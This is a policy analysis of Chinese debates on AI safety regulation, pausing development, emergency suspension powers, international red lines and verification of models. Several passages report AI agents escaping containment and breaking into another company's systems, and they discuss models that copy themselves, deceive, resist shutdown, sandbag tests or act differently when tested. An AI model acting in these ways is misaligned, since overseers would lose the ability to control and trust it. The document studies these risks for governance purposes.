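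A still more cautious regulator could restrict any system that might exceed its design, even without evidence that it had. Developers of general-purpose models do not specify everything the models will be able to do, and often discover their abilities after training, so "beyond its original design limits", read literally, could describe every frontier model. A rule meant to protect development would then stop most of it. Gao presumably meant limits on a system's permissions and behaviour, which are easier to write down.

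Recursive self-improvement exposes a different weakness in Gao's two criteria. A model built to do AI research that designs a more capable successor has stayed within its design and has not changed its own goals, but it may have shaped the successor's goals, perhaps in ways nobody intended. The criteria would miss this unless regulators treated the two models as one system. Amodei's speed limit addresses the process directly by giving people more time to examine each generation before it helps build another.

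Chinese regulators have their own reasons to take Xue's warning seriously. A rule that depends on recognising a dangerous system beforehand works worst when progress is sudden. According to The Straits Times, the Cyberspace Administration's 2025 safety framework says that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources and copy itself. Thorbecke reports that a more recent Chinese framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

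Gong's comparison with aviation implies strict regulation. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, however strong the demand. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet, as China's did in March 2019, when it became the first national regulator to ground Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. If China treated frontier models the same way, the government would decide when companies could release them, and market forces would set the pace only within those limits.

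The comparison also leaves out how aviation became safe. Engineers investigated thousands of accidents, each of which killed a limited number of people, and used what they learned to improve later aircraft. Developers can learn in the same way from reports of ordinary AI failures, such as an agent that deletes a company's files. Such reports would be much less useful if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

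### Why development comes first

The first argument for development is economic growth. In January 2026, Gong told a panel that China's AI Plus plan puts adoption ahead of building AGI. According to dig.watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), the plan aims for AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The panel expected AI to add 15 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, with about a quarter of it, or some 3.75 trillion dollars, in China.

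This is a strong argument against restricting the use of AI in factories or hospitals, but a weaker one against slowing frontier development. If growth comes mainly from adoption, Chinese companies could keep installing existing models while developers spent a few extra weeks testing the next one. However, Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, also lists scientific discovery and automated research among the plan's aims, and these may benefit more from better models. Even for these aims, a delay of a few months would only postpone most of the gains.

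The desire to catch up is a more direct reason for China to keep going. China is behind the United States and has far less computing power, so Chinese developers see a pause as time lost in a race they may still win. They also have less reason than American developers to think that their next model will be the first dangerous one, since American models will usually reach a given level of ability sooner. It is therefore sensible for American developers to slow down first, but Chinese models could still be dangerous, because a gap of eight months is short and developers hurrying to catch up may skip tests that the leaders performed.

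Amodei's condition most strengthens the third reason, the fear that a pause would lock in America's lead. A Chinese expert need not deny AI's risks to object to a mutual pause that keeps China in second place. This objection is weaker against a slowdown by American companies alone, unless Washington then pressed China to follow.

"Development is paramount" also goes further than the leadership's formula. Xi compares AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and control"), a commentary on Xi's July speech, says that safety measures do not shackle AI and that governance must advance whenever technology does. On 1 December, the day before Gao spoke, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system of AI development") called safety and control an increasingly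 important precondition for high-quality development. Neither text supports a slowdown, though an official who wanted one could quote both.

The formula depends on governance keeping up with the technology. Premier Li Qiang has warned that the world risks losing control of technologies such as AI if governments are too slow to regulate them, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. Li's solution is faster regulation. Chen Yixin concedes that laws and ethical rules often lag behind the technology. If officials cannot write rules fast enough to close that gap, the only other way to close it is to develop the technology more slowly. The official texts do not consider this case, which is where the American proposal makes the most sense.

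### Zhou Hui's power to stop

Zhou Hui of CASS considers the question in an essay that Concordia AI summarised at the end of 2025. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He finds the existing rules fragmented, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. He wants a comprehensive law covering AI from design and training to retirement, which would promote development, prevent risks and stop companies and public bodies from using AI to expand their power improperly.

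The State Council's power to suspend development or deployment would come after that law, as a legal "safety valve". Zhou would let the strongest developers continue at full speed until something went wrong or seemed about to, whereas pacing slows them routinely, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

That makes the trigger the most important part of the proposal. Zhou insists on strict criteria to prevent abuse, but Concordia AI's summary mentions no specific threshold. Gao's two kinds of system would be natural triggers, and an agent that had copied itself outside its test environment might be another. Xue's warning applies to all of them, because waiting for firm proof may delay a suspension until it is too late, while acting on suspicion alone could make a company lose months of work for nothing. A law could reduce the problem by allowing a suspension of a few days on limited evidence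 and requiring much more evidence to extend it.

Zhou guards against misuse mostly by keeping the power narrow. It would be temporary and apply to specific technologies, and only the central government could use it, so a local official or a ministry could not shut down a company on its own. A workable law would also have to say who assesses the evidence, how long a suspension may last and how a company can challenge it. Without such limits, investors might fear the power even if the government never used it.

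A new law would settle in advance who has to act, which could save hours in an emergency. It would also restrain officials from using safety as an excuse for something else. Chinese officials already have ways to stop a company without such a law. In November 2020, they halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

Most existing AI rules are not designed to slow development. The Straits Times reports that guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, so they concern systems that people already use. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, is broader. Zou Xuegeng (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* ("Protecting the healthy development of AI through cybersecurity law"), quotes its main paragraph on AI, which promises support for research and computing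 power along with better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law also raises the maximum fine for a company to 10 million yuan for especially serious breaches of network security duties. That would be a small sum for a large AI developer, and the company would pay it only after the damage was done.

Zou, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, approves of a more gradual approach. China has built on existing statutes, added ministry rules and court guidance, and revised them as cases accumulate. Zou does not oppose a power of suspension, but he says that strictness does not automatically bring safety and that good regulation requires continual adjustment. This works well for deepfakes and fraud, where courts see many cases, but they are unlikely to see a series of similar cases about AI that threatens human survival.

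Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law now. He would add the safety valve only after such a law, so their disagreement delays it too. The politics has become somewhat more favourable since he wrote. In May, Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on AI legislation. Chen Yixin has also asked for laws on research and development, which could cover a power like the one Zhou proposes, but neither development commits the government to adopting it.

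Even a well-drafted power would stop only developers whom Beijing can reach. If the State Council suspended a Chinese project because of a danger shared by every advanced model, American companies could continue. Zhou's proposed power would therefore protect much better against a faulty Chinese system than against a dangerous stage of AI development, because avoiding the latter would require both countries to stop.

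### What evidence would change their minds?

OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 both escaped environments meant to contain them, so by Gao's own criteria regulators should restrict such systems. Gao could answer that companies contained the damage and can repair the controls. His position would be harder to defend if models kept escaping despite better controls, especially if stronger models escaped more often. Targeted restrictions would then affect each new frontier model in turn, which would in practice slow frontier development.

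Gong has said that the decision should rest on evidence, so his view is the easiest to test. If companies reported every serious incident and the hours their agents had worked, a rise in incidents per million hours from one generation of models to the next would be evidence for slowing down, and a steady fall would be evidence for keeping the current pace. Market forces would not supply these figures, because companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents and do not pay the full cost of harm to others.

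Supporters of a power to stop AI development should also be willing to change their minds. If tests reliably predicted dangerous behaviour before a model finished training, and developers acted on the results, the State Council would rarely need to intervene. The case for the power would also be weaker if several generations of models stayed within their limits under hostile testing, although this could not rule out the sudden leap that the Cyberspace Administration describes.

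Technical evidence would do less to persuade those who fear that a slowdown would lock in America's lead, since their objection is political. They would need to see the United States make a sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with a lead of several months, and Amodei has said that the lead should remain. A US law that slowed American companies whether or not they kept their lead over China would be much stronger evidence, but Trump's remarks in September suggest that such a law is unlikely soon.

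Better incident reporting would help answer most of these questions. Gong wants China and the United States to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents governments must report. The two governments nominally have a channel, but Kanchwala notes that its current status is unclear. For now, the public knows mainly what companies choose to disclose. The escape of Kimi K3, the clearest Chinese case so far, was discovered in a British government laboratory.

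## Does sovereignty allow outside checks on Chinese AI?

The British laboratory could test Kimi K3 without Beijing's permission because Moonshot had published the model's weights. Outsiders with enough computing power can check any open-weight Chinese model this way. Sovereignty becomes a problem when they want to check what they cannot download: a company's unreleased models, its training data, records of what its agents have done, and the data centres where its models run. For these, foreigners need the company's consent and, in practice, the Chinese government's.

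### Three meanings of sovereignty

Chinese authors who write about AI use "sovereignty" in three senses. The most familiar is a state's right to choose its own rules. Li Yan of CICIR uses it this way when asking that global coordination respect "sovereignty differences". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, pairs national sovereignty with "AI governance rights". Sovereignty in this sense does not rule out inspection, because a state free to choose its own rules can also choose to sign a treaty that admits inspectors.

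Sovereignty can also mean control over the data and systems inside a country. Cai Cuihong relies on this meaning when she rejects "intrusive audits" of a model's parameters, training data or core engineering. This meaning conflicts most directly with inspection, since an inspector may want to see what Cai wants to protect.

Sovereignty can also mean freedom from dependence on foreign technology. Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng write about Europe's version of this in *Global AI Innovative Governance*. They describe the EU's "digital sovereignty" as an attempt to control the critical points in data, technology and rules. The EU started with the rules, hoping to repeat the "Brussels effect", law professor Anu Bradford's term for companies adopting European standards worldwide because they want to sell in Europe and find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere.

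Yu and Shu's figures show how little AI industry the EU has behind its rules. European companies hold less than 5 percent of the cloud market, and only 6 percent of the world's finance for AI start-ups goes to firms in the EU. In their account, the EU has lost control in three ways:

- It left the detailed standards to private bodies, whose membership fees keep out many civil society groups. These bodies were supposed to finish by April 2025 and fell at least eight months behind.
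- Companies chose which rules to accept. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.
- Other governments, including those of Japan and Singapore, wrote lighter rules instead of copying the European ones.

Yu and Shu call the result "norms without technology, order without foundation". They advise China to build on technology it controls and not to rush into a comprehensive AI law.

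Yu and Shu do not discuss foreign inspection of Chinese models, but their reasoning implies that China has less to fear from it than most countries. A country that cannot build advanced AI has to rely on others to tell it what a safety test measures. China can build it, so Chinese laboratories could help design an international test and would notice if it was biased. Yu and Shu may also underrate the power of a large market. A Chinese company that sells AI in the EU must already answer to European regulators, even though Europe produces few leading models.

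### Who could order a halt?

In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI, includes the quotation. The remark does not specify who would press the button or when.

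Li Yan has a fairly detailed answer to the second question. Li wants the international community to agree on two thresholds:

- A **yellow line** marks a high-alert risk. A model crosses it by showing abnormal abilities, overstepping its boundaries or tending towards dangerous behaviour. The response is a full assessment, closer monitoring, stronger safeguards and limits on where people may use the model.
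- A **red line** marks an intolerable risk. A model crosses it when there is a credible path to mass casualties, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Research and deployment must then stop immediately, and a third party must begin verification.

Zhou Hui would give the power of suspension to the Chinese government alone, whereas Li proposes mandatory international controls. Li also lists things that states should prohibit AI from doing, such as designing dangerous biological agents or carrying out large destructive cyberattacks on its own. AI would need human approval to copy itself, improve itself or extend its access from one system to another.

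The list and the thresholds can lead to different responses to the same incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they overstepped their boundaries, which calls for assessment and closer monitoring under the yellow line. They also extended their access to another company's systems without approval, which Li would prohibit outright. Someone would have to decide quickly which response applied, and Li does not specify who.

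Li does not name the third party either. Elsewhere in the article, Li assigns independent assessment to research institutions and oversight to international organisations, so either might qualify. But CAICT is also a third party when it tests a private Chinese company's model, so a government could carry out Li's whole scheme without admitting any foreigners.

It is also unclear what the third party would verify. Because the halt comes first, the verifiers might be checking that the danger was real or that the developer had stopped. They would need access to the model to confirm the danger, and might need access to the data centre to confirm the halt, since a developer could announce a suspension and keep training.

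Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group is more explicit about acting across borders. Once a potentially catastrophic risk has been identified, they want countries to be able to suspend dangerous research together, stop deployments, and restrict flows of money and technology. Their model is the emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO). This is a weak precedent for stopping anything, because the committee only advises the WHO's director-general, whose recommendations do not bind governments.

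In the longer term, they want a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly and "necessary implementation and oversight authority". States would gradually accept binding duties through international conventions. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to giving an international body power over a Chinese developer. But the group would refer the most sensitive risks to national representatives and, if necessary, senior leaders, which suggests governments would still make the final decision.

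The report's contributors include employees of CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax. These are among the organisations that would have to carry out or undergo such checks. But the list includes everyone who supplied material or comments, so it does not show that Alibaba or Tencent would accept an order to stop.

### What scientists meant by "verifiable"

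Several prominent Chinese experts had already endorsed international red lines in July 2025, at a Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together senior scientists from China and the West. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Concordia AI's own chief executive signed the closing statement. The signatories warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They asked frontier developers to provide assurance that their systems were safe, and called for global red lines on AI behaviour that others could verify and for more research into AI that is safe by design.

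A red line on behaviour is easier to verify than one on risk. Testers can observe whether a model copies itself, but they have to estimate whether it offers a credible path to mass casualties.

The signatories wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a summary of the meeting. Coordinating verification does not necessarily mean carrying out inspections, and an earlier statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describes a division of labour that could explain the choice of word. Developers would show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. The international body could set standards for verifying that each country enforces this, and countries that did not comply could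 lose access to markets.

Under that arrangement, Chinese officials would examine Chinese models, and foreigners would check the officials' work. Beijing would keep control of the weights and data. It would also keep the power to order a halt, although the threat of losing foreign customers could influence how it used that power. That threat would put little pressure on a military laboratory or a company that sells only in China.

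### Tools, certificates and inspectors

An outside check can mean a shared testing tool, a certificate that another country accepts, or an on-site inspection by foreign inspectors. Chinese authors have accepted the first two in print much more clearly than the third.

Shared tools would require the least from governments. Countries would build common testing platforms and sets of test questions, and each regulator could run the tests itself. Zeng and colleagues propose a "globally shared technical toolbox" of this kind. They also want a monitoring network, probably under the UN, through which countries would disclose what their frontier models can do and report safety incidents. The network would include regular joint tests whose results everyone could read. With the tools alone, foreigners would learn only what the Chinese regulator chose to publish. They would learn more from joint tests,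 but the group does not specify whether participants would see a model's weights or only its answers.

Mutual recognition of test results goes a step further. For example, a Chinese laboratory could test a Chinese model by an agreed method, and a regulator in Singapore would accept the certificate instead of repeating the test. No foreigner would enter the laboratory or see the model's weights. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, and Zeng and colleagues want the major economies to begin with high-risk uses.

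On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He was chairing the first meeting of a new working group on AI safety at TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards. His deputies on the group come from institutions that would have to make recognition work: CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state testing centre. The priorities that TC260 published four days later included agent safety and guardrails but did not mention mutual recognition.

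Mutual recognition also requires informative test results. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so a foreign regulator could not tell which product had passed. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, the scientists asked for "robust evaluation capacities", according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Without such capacities, two governments could accept each other's certificates and still learn little about the models' most dangerous abilities.

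Even with good tests, the foreign regulator would have to trust the laboratory. A certificate from a state laboratory in China or the United States may not reassure the other government, which will suspect the laboratory favours its own country's companies. Mutual recognition would be easier between trading partners that are not rivals, so China could try it with Singapore long before trying it with the United States.

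On-site inspection would let foreigners directly examine things such as the computers, the logs and perhaps the model. None of these Chinese authors explicitly proposes it for AI. Zeng and colleagues praise the "rigorous inspections" of the International Atomic Energy Agency and cite its verification system as relevant experience for monitoring frontier models. But their proposals rely on disclosure, joint tests and reviews of whether governments keep their promises.

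Dong Ting of CISS comes closest to accepting outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that cooperation should not wait until trust is rebuilt. Cold War arms control used satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. For AI, Dong recommends tests that third parties can repeat, together with technical evidence that reveals little sensitive information. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could also prove to an outsider that an event occurred without revealing the model's weights or data.

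Suppose China and the United States agreed that no company would release a powerful model before it had passed a certain test. In a simplified version of Dong's idea:

1. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model. Anyone can later use it to confirm that the model has not changed, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The company runs the agreed test on its own computers.
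3. Its software produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the recorded answers.
4. The other government checks the proof without seeing the model.

This would meet Cai's objection to intrusive audits, if engineers can make such proofs practical for very large models. It would not reveal a second model that the company had never declared, and finding undeclared activity is a large part of an inspector's job. Dong also acknowledges that models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, on the assumption that states may try to cheat.

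### The case against letting outsiders in

The sovereignty objection is strongest when rivals design the test. Dong, who favours verification, also makes this complaint. American institutions wrote most of the standards by which American companies judge their own models, and in Dong's view access to Anthropic's Mythos depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. If China accepted those standards, Washington could use a failed test as a reason to keep Chinese products out. Designing the tests jointly would reduce this danger, although Dong expects the two countries to keep arguing about where to set the red lines and where the test data should come from.

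Inspection can also expose secrets unrelated to safety. A visitor to a Chinese data centre would learn how many advanced chips it has and who made them, which American export-control officials would want to know. A thorough test reveals a model's weaknesses, which an intelligence service could exploit. These risks are good reasons to limit what inspectors see and whom they may tell, but they do not justify refusing every check, since a proof of the kind Dong describes would reveal neither the chips nor the weights.

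The usual reply is that states already accept limits in other fields because those limits make them safer. Zeng and colleagues point to nuclear safety, aviation and public health. Parties to the convention on nuclear accidents must notify other states if radiation may cross a border, and each benefits when its neighbours do the same. Common aviation standards and audits protect a country's citizens when they fly on foreign airlines.

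China allows foreign inspectors in some fields. It has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear facilities that it has chosen to offer. It agreed to both as a sovereign state. An official who says that sovereignty forbids foreign inspection of AI would therefore have to explain why AI differs from these fields.

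One answer is that sovereignty may limit outside checks, because a hospital and an army can use the same model. China has not opened its nuclear weapons programme to international inspectors, and it will probably treat military AI the same way. If the armed forces also use a company's most capable model, inspectors might not be able to examine the system that worries them most.

Public health is a less encouraging precedent than Zeng and colleagues suggest. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. An inspection after an AI accident would resemble that dispute more than a routine aviation audit, because foreign governments would already suspect a Chinese institution and Beijing would expect them to blame it. Countries would have a better chance of agreeing on access before an accident, when nobody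 knows whose model will fail.

Zeng and colleagues also list the chemical and biological weapons conventions together as examples of cooperation and transparency, but only the chemical one has inspectors. AI resembles both fields in some ways. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is about as hard to hide as a chemical plant, but a finished model fits on a few disks that a government could move as easily as a biological sample. Inspectors could therefore monitor the training of new models much more easily than they could confirm that a developer had deleted an old one.

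Any inspections China accepted would have to cover American companies too, and Washington also objects on sovereignty grounds. When the UN appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate", Concordia AI reports. It objected even though the panel has no power to inspect anyone. While Washington holds this view, Beijing can support international verification in principle with little risk of having to open a Chinese laboratory to inspectors.

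## How much do these debates reveal or shape Chinese policy?

Endorsements that require no concessions from Beijing, such as its support for international verification, tell outsiders little about what China would accept. Much Chinese expert writing is also hard to interpret. An article may contain what its author believes, what the author's employer wants foreigners to hear, or whatever the editor was willing to print. Its author may also have helped write the policy it discusses.

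### How to read the experts

Censorship affects some subjects more than others. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons. The host, Jordan Schneider, objected that people in China can discuss terrorism and organised crime on social media only after officials have announced arrests. If so, silence online is poor evidence that nobody is worried. Scholars have more room to discuss these risks. CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), published in March, contains six essays in Chinese on the subject.

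Professors whose funding and promotion depend on the state also have good reason to choose questions that officials want answered. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

How Chinese views are presented can also depend on the intended reader. An English-language article from Tsinghua CISS reports that "a similar consensus is emerging in China" about preparing for AGI, and cites the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. Both reports may be accurate, but the views of two company founders are weak evidence of a national consensus.

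Translators then make their own selection. ChinAI's readers vote on which Chinese text it translates next (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so what reaches English depends partly on what already interests foreigners. Foreigners who read only newsletters about catastrophic risk would miss the topics that Geopolitechs reports most Chinese experts and industry people focus on: American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules, human-like chatbots and copyright.

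Some simple checks help:

- **Compare the author's Chinese and English texts.** If a claim appears in both, it is less likely to be a message for foreigners.
- **Note the supervising body.** An article that repeats the policy of the ministry above it reveals little about independent opinion. An article that departs from the policy may reveal a disagreement or a coming change.
- **Look for claims that could cost the author something,** such as criticism of Beijing or support for an unpopular restriction.

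Xiao Qian of CISS has made the same argument to Chinese readers as to foreign ones. Her case for limited cooperation appeared in English in May 2026 and opened the collection that CISS published in Chinese a month later. She also wrote one of the six Chinese essays on misuse in March. But those essays followed talks in Munich with Brookings and another foreign organisation, so even her writing in Chinese may start from questions that foreigners raised.

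Her support for dialogue is less informative because she works at a centre known for its talks with Americans, where almost anyone would favour more of them. Her complaint in September that Beijing had published no clear agenda for the government talks is better evidence, because it mildly embarrassed officials just before a summit, although publishing it in an American magazine probably reduced the risk. She probably means what she writes about limited cooperation, and the authorities appear to tolerate it. Her articles are still a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators will offer.

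Reading more than one text by the same person also helps. Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", co-wrote a 2021 paper about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that without enough countermeasures "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". By July 2024, Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility. These views are compatible, since Gao would still restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, but someone quoting only one text could present Gao as either alarmist or reckless.

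### How experts built a Chinese safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a good test of expert influence because a small group of experts wanted such a body and it was created. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

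In 2023, Chinese scientists signed international statements on the risk of extinction from AI, and that November China attended Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes there. This gave Chinese experts an argument for a Chinese institute that officials could accept without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Other countries were building institutes whose staff would talk to one another, and China had no institute to represent it. Beijing has long feared exclusion from international rule-making, and Sheehan points out that this fear was also reason enough to attend the Bletchley summit.

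At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. A month later, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety in its five-year policy document, the Third Plenum decision. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, and some set up websites that purported to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed the UN a slide naming a network that resembled such an institute, but no announcement followed for months.

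The experts finally launched CnAISDA in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. They had the connections to do it. Fu Ying came from the Foreign Ministry, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Xi had publicly praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a letter. They also avoided a contest between existing institutions by making the new body a network of them, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. One member, an industry ministry centre with little background in AI, may be there to represent development interests.

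CnAISDA issued its founding proposal in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. Both mention AI systems that may bring "catastrophic or existential risks", so that warning was not reserved for foreign readers. But in English CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds", which suggests measurable limits, while in Chinese it calls only for early warnings. The English version welcomes countries' willingness to cooperate on AI safety and governance, and the Chinese version adds development. CnAISDA's name also puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese. CnAISDA presented the document in Paris, so the Chinese text may have had few readers in China.

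CnAISDA has done more to represent China than to check Chinese models. In July 2025, it hosted a safety session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) ("China AI safety commitments framework released"), an official from a centre under the state planning commission spoke there, and member institutions announced company commitments. These extended a pledge that 17 companies had signed the previous December, adding promises on frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT said it would implement the commitments through disclosure and testing.

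That autumn, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek had signed the December pledge but not the new one. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. The article found that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against dangers that could affect the whole world.

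The experts evidently influenced who speaks for China abroad, but there is less evidence that they changed what Chinese developers must do. Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi suggests that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, and they also cite a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. The official account of that session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. But the Third Plenum decision had already placed AI safety beside disaster relief and biosecurity in July 2024, seven months before CnAISDA existed, so the leaders may not have needed its prompting.

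CnAISDA's members may have more influence on policy than the association itself. Zhou Bowen, one of its listed leaders, now chairs the working group on AI safety at TC260, the standards committee, and one of his deputies comes from CAICT. Both therefore have a direct part in writing standards that companies will have to follow. Zhou might well have received the post without his role in CnAISDA, because he runs one of the country's main state-backed laboratories.

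### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks and countermeasures. The committee has issued a new version each September since 2024, so readers can see when particular concerns reached an official text.

The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, partly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) pointed out that the framework already included the possibility that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from people. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that the framework's technical measures largely lacked provisions for such risks.

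Version 2.0, released in September 2025, was much more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Version 2.0 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave sensitive data in those fields out of training. It also suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the attention to such extreme risks was among the most important changes.

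Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. In the passages that MIRI quotes and summarises, the committee describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement and asks whether AI could evolve beyond human control. It lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models. It also discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests.

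Experts had warned of most of these dangers first, but technology had also changed before each version appeared:

| Version | Frontier risks it covered | Earlier expert warnings | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (2024) | AI seizes control from people | Gao's 2021 paper; Yao's and Xue's article on extreme risks | ChatGPT; the Third Plenum decision |
| 2.0 (2025) | Weapons knowledge, open-weight models, emergency shutdown | The July 2025 statement in Shanghai by Chinese and Western scientists | DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models |
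| 3.0 (2026) | Self-improvement, deception, resistance to shutdown | The November 2025 report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Mythos; the July accident at Hugging Face |

The order of events therefore cannot settle the question. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese thinking evolved largely in response to the technology, though groups within China had also promoted the issue and gained some attention from leaders. TC260 itself had raised the possibility of self-improving algorithms in a 2019 white paper, before any of the warnings in the table.

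Experts also work with the government rather than entirely apart from it. Sheehan and Singer report that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to version 2.0 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Officials decided which of the experts' proposals to keep. A draft with comments from both groups would show the experts' influence most clearly, but nobody has published one.

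Without such a draft, the best evidence of expert influence is detail that events alone cannot explain. By September 2025, no one had carried out a well-known attack with a biological weapon designed by AI, yet version 2.0 recommended removing dangerous data from training. Someone who knew the research must have proposed this, although the drafters could have taken the idea from foreign papers rather than from Chinese advocates. Version 3.0 is weaker evidence, because the accidents and company reports of 2026 could have made officials worry about models escaping even if they had never listened to Zeng Yi.

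The phrase "always under human control" is probably the best documented case of Chinese experts changing what the leadership says about AI risk. An expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, asked in 2021 that AI remain so, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words two years later. Xi had called for "controllable" AI in 2018, but Sheehan thinks that official uses of this older term mostly concerned national security and the state's control of the technology. If so, the committee helped to add a different idea, that people must be able to control the machine.

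### From official text to company practice

Texts like these can lead to rules faster in China than in the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards that would implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 asked organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers. They also note that officials released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week and presented a different initiative at the UN the following week.

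The first standards to take effect, however, covered the labelling of AI-generated content, an old concern of the censors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later TC260 report on AI agents, which proposes eight more standards. The report deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it includes a few measures that could help people keep control of agents. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. Its stated targets include data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

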